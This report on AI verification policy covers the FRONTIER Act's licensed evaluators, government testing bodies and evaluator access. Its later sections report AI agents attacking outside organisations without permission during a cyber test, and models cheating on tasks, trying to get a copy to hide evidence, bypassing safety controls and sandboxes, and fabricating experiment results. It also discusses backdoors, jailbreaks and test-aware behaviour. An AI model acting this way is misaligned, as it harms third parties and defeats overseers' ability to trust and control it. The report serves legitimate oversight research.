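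| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Retain an IVO |

The yearly auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, while an IVO assesses whether that framework is good enough. If Heron's developer had promised only short tests, and had run them, it could pass the audit and still fail the IVO's assessment.

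Both upper tiers depend on revenue as well as spending. A company that spent $20 billion on a model and used it only in-house, without selling anything, would need neither an auditor nor an IVO. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

An IVO assesses only catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Heron's bad runs, at $100,000 each, are far below the $1 billion threshold. An IVO would have to argue that the same behavior could cause a catastrophe elsewhere, for example in a model that manages a power grid.

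A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this standard could allow a model that promises $100 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is only $50 billion. Two competent IVOs could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same model, since they would have to estimate both its benefits and its risk. Under the June draft, as Hadfield described it, a government body would have set the acceptable level of risk with advice from security agencies and outside experts. The July text gives the government a smaller role in setting that level, although the Under Secretary can still set minimum requirements for assessments.

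An applicant for a license submits a plan that lists its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will keep up with new technology. The plan must also explain how the applicant would prescribe fixes and check that the developer makes them. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on these decisions. The bill leaves room for competing methods because it does not prescribe one.

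The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers have a year from the first license to retain an IVO. Even if the first license were issued the same day as the rules, a developer could wait about 18 months after the bill became law to retain an IVO, and the IVO's first report might take another six months.

**Access.** The developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information the work reasonably requires. This is the deepest of the four levels of access, which includes the company's own logs and decisions, and it covers models the developer uses only internally. In Heron's case, an IVO could read the engineers' logs and make the connection between the bad runs that everyone else had missed. The developer may impose narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, but the IVO must describe any serious limit on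 its access in its report.

Hadfield and Fathom both compare verification to a crash test of the product. The July text, however, defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and does not expressly require the IVO to test a model. An IVO would still be unwise to skip testing, because it could lose its license over a model it had wrongly approved.

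The IVO must report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't persuade the IVO to soften a finished report before the government sees it, though the two can still discuss the findings while the IVO is writing. The yearly audit offers less protection because the auditor reports to the developer, which then sends the government a redacted copy.

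Suppose an IVO delivers a report on March 1 that recommends better monitoring of long jobs. The developer has until March 15 to explain in writing how it will respond. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether the planned response is enough. By March 31 the developer must send the government a summary that includes the opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report. If the IVO later learns something that overturns its findings, such as a new ability in the model, it has seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments at any time, including ones to reproduce an earlier result.

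A developer that ignores these deadlines faces penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the bill contains no express penalty for answering on time and rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary would decide by rule when corrective action becomes mandatory, so much of an IVO's practical influence would depend on rules that do not exist yet.

If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO cannot stop a model itself, but the Secretary can suspend it for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days on a full one. Breaking such an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

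The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if it seriously departs from the plan, if it loses its independence or if it fails to meet its other duties. An IVO also loses its license if advances in technology make its methods obsolete or if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, two grounds that are closer to the original idea of regulatory markets. In the second case, it can keep the license by proving that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That defense rewards IVOs for finding problems, but it may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

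### What an IVO has at stake

A very large developer chooses and hires its own licensed IVO, much as a company hires an auditor. A later section examines how this affects an evaluator's judgment. The bill also protects the IVO if its judgment proves wrong.

An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, provided it had a license at the time. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from the IVO's willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Nobody could sue the IVO over property damage from a catastrophe, even if it had lied. The immunity applies only to catastrophes, so an IVO could in principle be sued over a $10 million loss but not over a $10 billion one.

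Without such protection, few testing firms would apply for a license, because none could pay for a catastrophe and one missed danger could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established best practices, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. The bill's immunity, by contrast, does not depend on how well the IVO did its work.

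The IVO still has its license and reputation at stake. These can matter a great deal to a firm that does nothing else, because it could lose every client after one scandal. But an IVO that earns $50 million a year from its license stands to lose the same income whether the model it approved does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, while an insurer's loss grows with the damage up to the policy limit. The threat of revocation also weakens if only two or three IVOs exist, since closing one could leave the largest developers without an examiner. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this danger, since they would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they remain.

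### Support, objections and rival drafts

Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification. In September OpenAI backed parts of it, including the independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never supported a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, wanted changes to the bill but called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date (Capitol Releases).

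Much of the opposition concerns the states. The bill would bar them from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* cites laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples. Unlike the June draft's restriction, this one has no expiry date. Connecticut's pilot would probably survive because it is voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to the restriction and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. Such a route matters for verification because an IVO has to request records and may not know which ones to request. An employee who had noticed Heron's bad runs could tell the IVO about them.

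Anthropic has proposed a looser arrangement in a confidential draft bill that it had been showing to members of Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department instead of obtaining a license, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government would know who the evaluators are, but their methods would not need prior approval, which the FRONTIER Act's licensing does require. Anthropic said the draft reflected a policy framework it had published in June, but Fathom's account of that framework included evaluator licensing, pooled funding, and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

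Both bills use a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and both give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when an IVO determines that the danger exists, but under Anthropic's draft they start when the evaluator finishes its assessment, which could be weeks after it first saw the problem.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

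A rival plan appeared in the House on November 19. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the SAFE AI Act, which would also require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. The bill differs most clearly from the FRONTIER Act in letting states adopt stronger protections.

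None of the federal plans had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to House committees on July 23, with three sponsors from each party. On November 19, the day the rival outline came out, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, so the details of the July bill may change. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Connecticut's is the only one of these certification schemes that a legislature has approved.

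### AI Assurance Levels

A license would show that an IVO is competent, but readers of its report also need to know how much the IVO checked and how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues, in a project led from AVERI, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Heron helps show what an audit at each level could conclude.

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and draws conclusions mainly about one system. It could report that Heron behaved well in the tests it ran. It could not vouch for how the company uses Heron internally, or for records it never saw.
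- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a look at the company as a whole. An auditor might find the bad runs in the engineers' logs and ask why nobody had acted on them. It would still be assuming that the logs were broadly genuine and complete.
- AAL-3 leaves fewer assumptions unchecked. An auditor would look for its own evidence that the logs were complete, for example by comparing them with records of computer use. It could be more confident that it had seen the important problems, but it could not rule out a determined deception.
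- AAL-4 is the only level at which an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. It could conclude that the developer had not hidden a more dangerous version of Heron.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels infeasible today, for technical and organizational reasons, and want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research that would make them feasible. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A verdict on Heron might lapse when the developer gives it a new tool.

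The FRONTIER Act guarantees enough access for roughly an AAL-2 audit. The bill sets no minimum level of assurance, although the Under Secretary could add one. It requires the person in charge of each assessment to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. Until AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits become feasible, that person will be relying partly on the developer's honesty.

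## The case for government evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act, a private firm would examine the developer, but the government would make the developer open its records and could suspend the model. Supporters of government evaluators want the state to do the examining too. Rishi Sunak, who created Britain's AI Security Institute as prime minister, says companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The New York Times, 2026).

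Supporters of government evaluators can also point to car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) explains. The United States has no equivalent for AI models.

### Rules that apply before harm occurs

Daniel Schwarcz, who specializes in insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who specializes in cybersecurity policy, favor government rules largely because they expect insurance to fail. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they argue that only rules that apply before any harm occurs are likely to significantly change how companies audit, test and protect their AI systems.

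Schwarcz and Wolff reason that because companies facing lawsuits buy insurance, the effect of liability depends on how insurers set their prices. To charge careful developers less, an insurer has to know how often AI causes each kind of harm, which precautions prevent it, and whether a given developer has taken them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to know too little about all of this and to charge by company size and industry instead, as they say most cyber insurers do. A developer that doubled its testing would then pay the same premium as before.

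Much of the missing information never reaches insurers. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim may not find out that AI was involved, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about their own failures. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough for insurers to predict.

Schwarcz and Wolff concede in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards and preventing catastrophes. Regulators don't start out knowing more, but they can order every company to report its incidents and precautions, while an insurer hears mainly from its own customers. Over time, those reports could show which precautions work, and insurers could use them too. Schwarcz and Wolff regret that the United States had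 no broad law on reporting cyberattacks until 2022, a delay they attribute to officials' hope that insurers would collect the data.

They praise SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. The law limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, so it relies on disclosure much more than on deterrence.

An article from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argues that insurers have considerable room to reduce harm and that policymakers should intervene to help them do it. A commentary from the same institute points out that the most common kinds of ex ante rules require officials to identify the right precautions early, while best practices are still developing. That is a good objection to a law that prescribes a particular test, but it has less force against a duty to report incidents, since officials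 can require reports without knowing what will be in them.

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument supports compulsory reporting, audits and tests, but it does not show who should carry out the tests. A licensed certifier could run them under the FRONTIER Act, so supporters of government evaluators need further reasons for giving the job to the state.

### Why a public body should do the testing

One reason is that AI can harm people who are not the developer's customers. According to a third Institute for Law & AI article, whose author strongly favors liability, developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI, while outsiders bear most of the risk without having agreed to it. Suppose Heron breaks into a hospital that has never bought an AI product. An insurer has a financial reason to prevent this only if the hospital could make a claim, and a certifier works under a contract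 with the developer. A public evaluator has a duty to the hospital's patients whether or not anyone can sue.

The same article argues that liability alone will not solve the public good problem with safety research, which also benefits a developer's rivals. A government can pay for that research on everyone's behalf. The AI Security Institute has more than £15 million for research grants and gives away testing software called Inspect, which its American counterpart also uses.

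Governments can also compel access. A developer may refuse a private evaluator's request for its incident records, but a government can require the developer by law to hand them over and fine it if it doesn't. Most governments have not given their evaluators this power.

Governments also have the advantage of secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would help an attacker, an evaluator has to know which steps are hard and whether the advice gets them right. Publishing all of that information would help attackers too. Governments employ people who have this knowledge and give them secure places to work. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that the agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings and that experts from across government can take part.

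A public evaluator also avoids the issuer-pays conflict that AI Frontiers attributes to licensed certifiers, because it takes no fees from the companies it examines. Its officials can still have personal conflicts. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026.

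Finally, a government can stop a release, as the US government did with Fable 5. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department and that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. No insurer or certifier could have issued such an order. But the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic described as an "export controls directive," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check the evidence behind it.

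### Britain's AI Security Institute

The institute is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no regulatory power, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Sunak announced it at an AI safety summit in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him how fast their technology was advancing.

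It has more money than most public evaluators. It gets £66 million a year and has priority access to a national computing program worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

The institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behavior. The New York Times watched four of its experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute reports such weaknesses to the developers, which try to fix them and report back. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

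According to the newspaper, the institute's researchers are not told how developers train their top models. The institute, however, says that its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches. It also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

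### CAISSI and Executive Order 14409

CAISSI is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It used the initials CAISI until the fall of 2026. According to the department, President Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a center with a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. The center also compares American systems with those of adversaries. It is also charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes it an advocate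 for the industry as well as an examiner.

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none.

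Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the leading role in cyber testing to other agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to complete two tasks within 60 days.

One was to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model," and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The other was to design a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government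 choose these partners together.

A developer can ignore all this without breaking any rule. The order explicitly bars using this part of it to require a license or any other government permission before a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the dangers. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

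The tests are also limited because they measure capability, not propensity. An evaluator could rate Heron's hacking skills correctly and still not know that it enters systems without permission during long jobs.

Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it had still not released the text in September. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, but secrecy also makes the evaluator harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It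 proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union. Unlike the British and American bodies, it has the legal power to demand answers. The Commission set it up in 2024 and planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. In 2025 the office also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help assessing the risks of advanced models.

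Its powers come from the EU's AI Act, which has special rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk." The act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They do not need permission to release a model, but the Commission, acting largely through the AI Office, has four main powers over them:

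- **Information.** Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that the act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to check that they are following the rules.
- **Access to the model.** Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. It can require access through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the work.
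- **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to comply with the act or, if an evaluation has raised serious concerns, to reduce a systemic risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines.** Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a corrective measure can face such a fine. For a company with revenue of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

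The rules for developers took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but would not change the dates for general-purpose models. The amendments would also give the AI Office authority over products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

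On paper, these powers come closest to what supporters of government evaluators want. But they are too new to be evidence of how a public evaluator with legal force behaves, since the Commission gained them about two weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack by OpenAI's models.

### What a government evaluation produces

Two American reports from July 2026 show what government evaluators can do without a developer's cooperation. Both concern Chinese models whose developers had published the weights, or planned to, for anyone to download and run.

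CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out about three weeks after the model's release. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Z.ai had claimed that the model was roughly as good at coding as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI checked this with a test in which models translate programs from one programming language to another. The test is private, so developers cannot have trained their models on its questions. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

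The report also covers safeguards, on which Z.ai had published no results. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten tasks in which it had to work as an agent and build an attack on a known software flaw. The model never refused, even over as many as 300 turns. An evaluator who had used only the 30 requests would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

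CAISI and the British institute then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results on July 23, a week after the model came out. The evaluators used two tests and ran the American models with some safeguards switched off.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome: overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
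| The same test: flaws for which the model gained the power to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Attacking a simulated company network in 32 steps: average step reached | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The simulated network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through it. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds once could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Small differences in the other scores also call for caution, since GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the Chrome test in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier.

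CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The AI Security Institute had reported the same limitations in its tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and said it could not tell whether that model could attack a well-defended system.

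This test did not require Moonshot to hire anyone, whereas an insurer or certifier would normally have needed Moonshot as a customer. But most American companies use models from American developers, and CAISI's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing the results.

In 2026 the British institute discovered by accident that AI agents it was testing had acted against real people and organizations without permission. AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that this happened in a routine cybersecurity challenge, which the institute ran with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the figures: across 122 runs with several models, the institute found 19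 such actions in 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

Some agents attacked outsiders in about 8% of runs, though they were not supposed to. Public evaluators rarely publish this kind of evidence about propensity. The rate for ordinary customers could be quite different because they use the models with all the filters on. The incident also shows that a public evaluator can lose control of a test, as developers and a private testing firm did that year. Disclosing the incident gave other evaluators a chance to check their own systems.

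### Speed, pay and knowledge

Supporters of private evaluators reply that governments are slower than developers, pay less and know less. Trout and colleagues cite Franklin's success against fire, which they credit to market incentives rather than regulation. Ball and Hadfield also doubt that a government could keep up with AI. People inside government share this worry. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with the institutions that have to respond.

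Critics are right that governments make law slowly, but government evaluators can test models quickly. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and could not fine a developer under the rules for general-purpose models until two years later. The British institute, however, published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and the joint test of Kimi K3 took a week. A law that gives an evaluator broad powers and lets it choose its own tests would not need rewriting every time models improve.

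Pay is a harder problem. Staff at the British institute, apart from its senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty," which suggests they don't expect to stay. Still, the institute's leaders include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a public body can hire experts if enough of them believe in the work, though CAISSI has much less to offer them.

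Good tests are expensive too. In July 2026 the British institute warned that evaluations with small computing budgets can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). CAISSI's annual budget is a thousandth of the $10 billion that a developer must have spent over three years to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

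Developers know more than government evaluators about how they built their models, but they don't always know how those models will behave. The British team found weaknesses in every leading model, including those of companies with large safety departments. Government evaluators may also know things about weapons and attacks that developers don't. They know less about training methods and internal incidents, such as Heron's bad runs, which left traces in its developer's logs. Supporters answer that a government can order a developer to hand over that information. The EU has passed a law that lets its evaluator do so, while the British and American bodies can still only request it.

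## How much of a model each evaluator gets to see

Private evaluators and the British and American government institutes mostly depend on what a developer agrees to show them. One evaluator may get a week to question the model, while another may read the company's own records and interview its staff.

### Why queries alone fall short

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outsiders testing the leading models could do little more than send them questions and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that no one can rigorously audit a model with so little access. Several coauthors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access, but their argument is mostly technical.

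A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears when the model reads a particular phrase. If the phrase is a random string of 12 letters, there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities, far too many for an auditor to find the right one by trying them.

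An evaluator who can only query a system also can't tell which part of it is responsible for an answer. When a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that a determined attacker could get around. A developer that learns the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a request most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, instead of trying changes at random. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous skill remains despite the training that taught it to refuse. Company records can show the auditor where testing has been thin, for example if the developer tested the model thoroughly in English but hardly at all in Hindi.

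Developers worry that deeper access could lead to theft of the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work in a secure room under strict contracts. Other industries already use such contracts for audits.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of queries. It treats them as the minimum for an informative audit and asks when auditors need more. Queries work on any kind of model and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper also argues that their results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That was a reasonable assumption for older software, but it fails if a model can detect that it is being tested.

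### What deeper access has added

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could examine the reasoning the model wrote before answering. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of this reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on purpose. A test score could not have shown this, because a model that fails deliberately gets the same score as one that lacks the skill. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist," which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

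Cheating was a bigger problem a year later. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

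| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An evaluator who checked only whether each final answer passed would have reported the highest figure without knowing anything was wrong.

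OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, but warned that if later models seem better behaved, they may only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

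Company logs are especially useful for finding rare behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a few cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls or started helper agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic found these cases by monitoring its own staff's use of the model, and they made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. At that rate, an outside tester would need at least 30,000 responses to similar work for a 95% chance of seeing one.

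Anthropic also has tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that one of its two strategies for a computer game had won decisively "in my runs," though it had no way to run the game. The tools indicated that the model was inventing the experiment as it wrote. Such readouts are interpretations and could be wrong, but the session record confirmed that no run had taken place.

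Anthropic itself made both of these discoveries and ran most of the tests in the system card. One outside testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed-off environment where a model works, to read files it was not supposed to reach.

### Models that recognize a test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the results are a less reliable guide to how it behaves outside the test.

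By October 2025, the problem had begun to affect published results. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage from its report on the model that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The tests placed the model in extreme situations where it could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation.

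A few months later Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains that the model's outputs identified the situation as a test so often that Apollo considered its own results unreliable. The paper also studied six models with public weights and found that all of them distinguished internally between tests and ordinary use.

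Models often show awareness of being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on a system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, reports that in the company's tests of behavior, the model showed clear signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns but mentioned it in only 1.1%. Someone who read only the model's words would therefore have missed about six in seven of the clear cases. Anthropic found the rest by examining the model's internals, which few outsiders can do.

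The rate seems to be rising. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects Anthropic's figures for four recent models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did.

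| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post's complaint is that Anthropic does not report whether evaluation awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to discount the good results. Anthropic acknowledges some of the uncertainty in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

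A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark lowered the rate to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

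Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they had reason to think someone was watching and when they did not. Only five had a gap above one percentage point. A 2026 study also found that models which say they are in a test mostly behave as they otherwise would. Most models so far seem to recognize tests much more often than they act on that recognition, but the results for Fable 5.2 are a reason not to assume that this will last.

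A model could also pass a test by misbehaving very rarely. To see whether Mythos 5.1 could do this, Anthropic told it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. The model sometimes took the action when the instructions supplied a source of randomness or a method for producing it. Without that help, it never did so in 4,000 attempts, where following the instruction would have meant about 40. For now, the model seems unable to misbehave at such a low rate without help.

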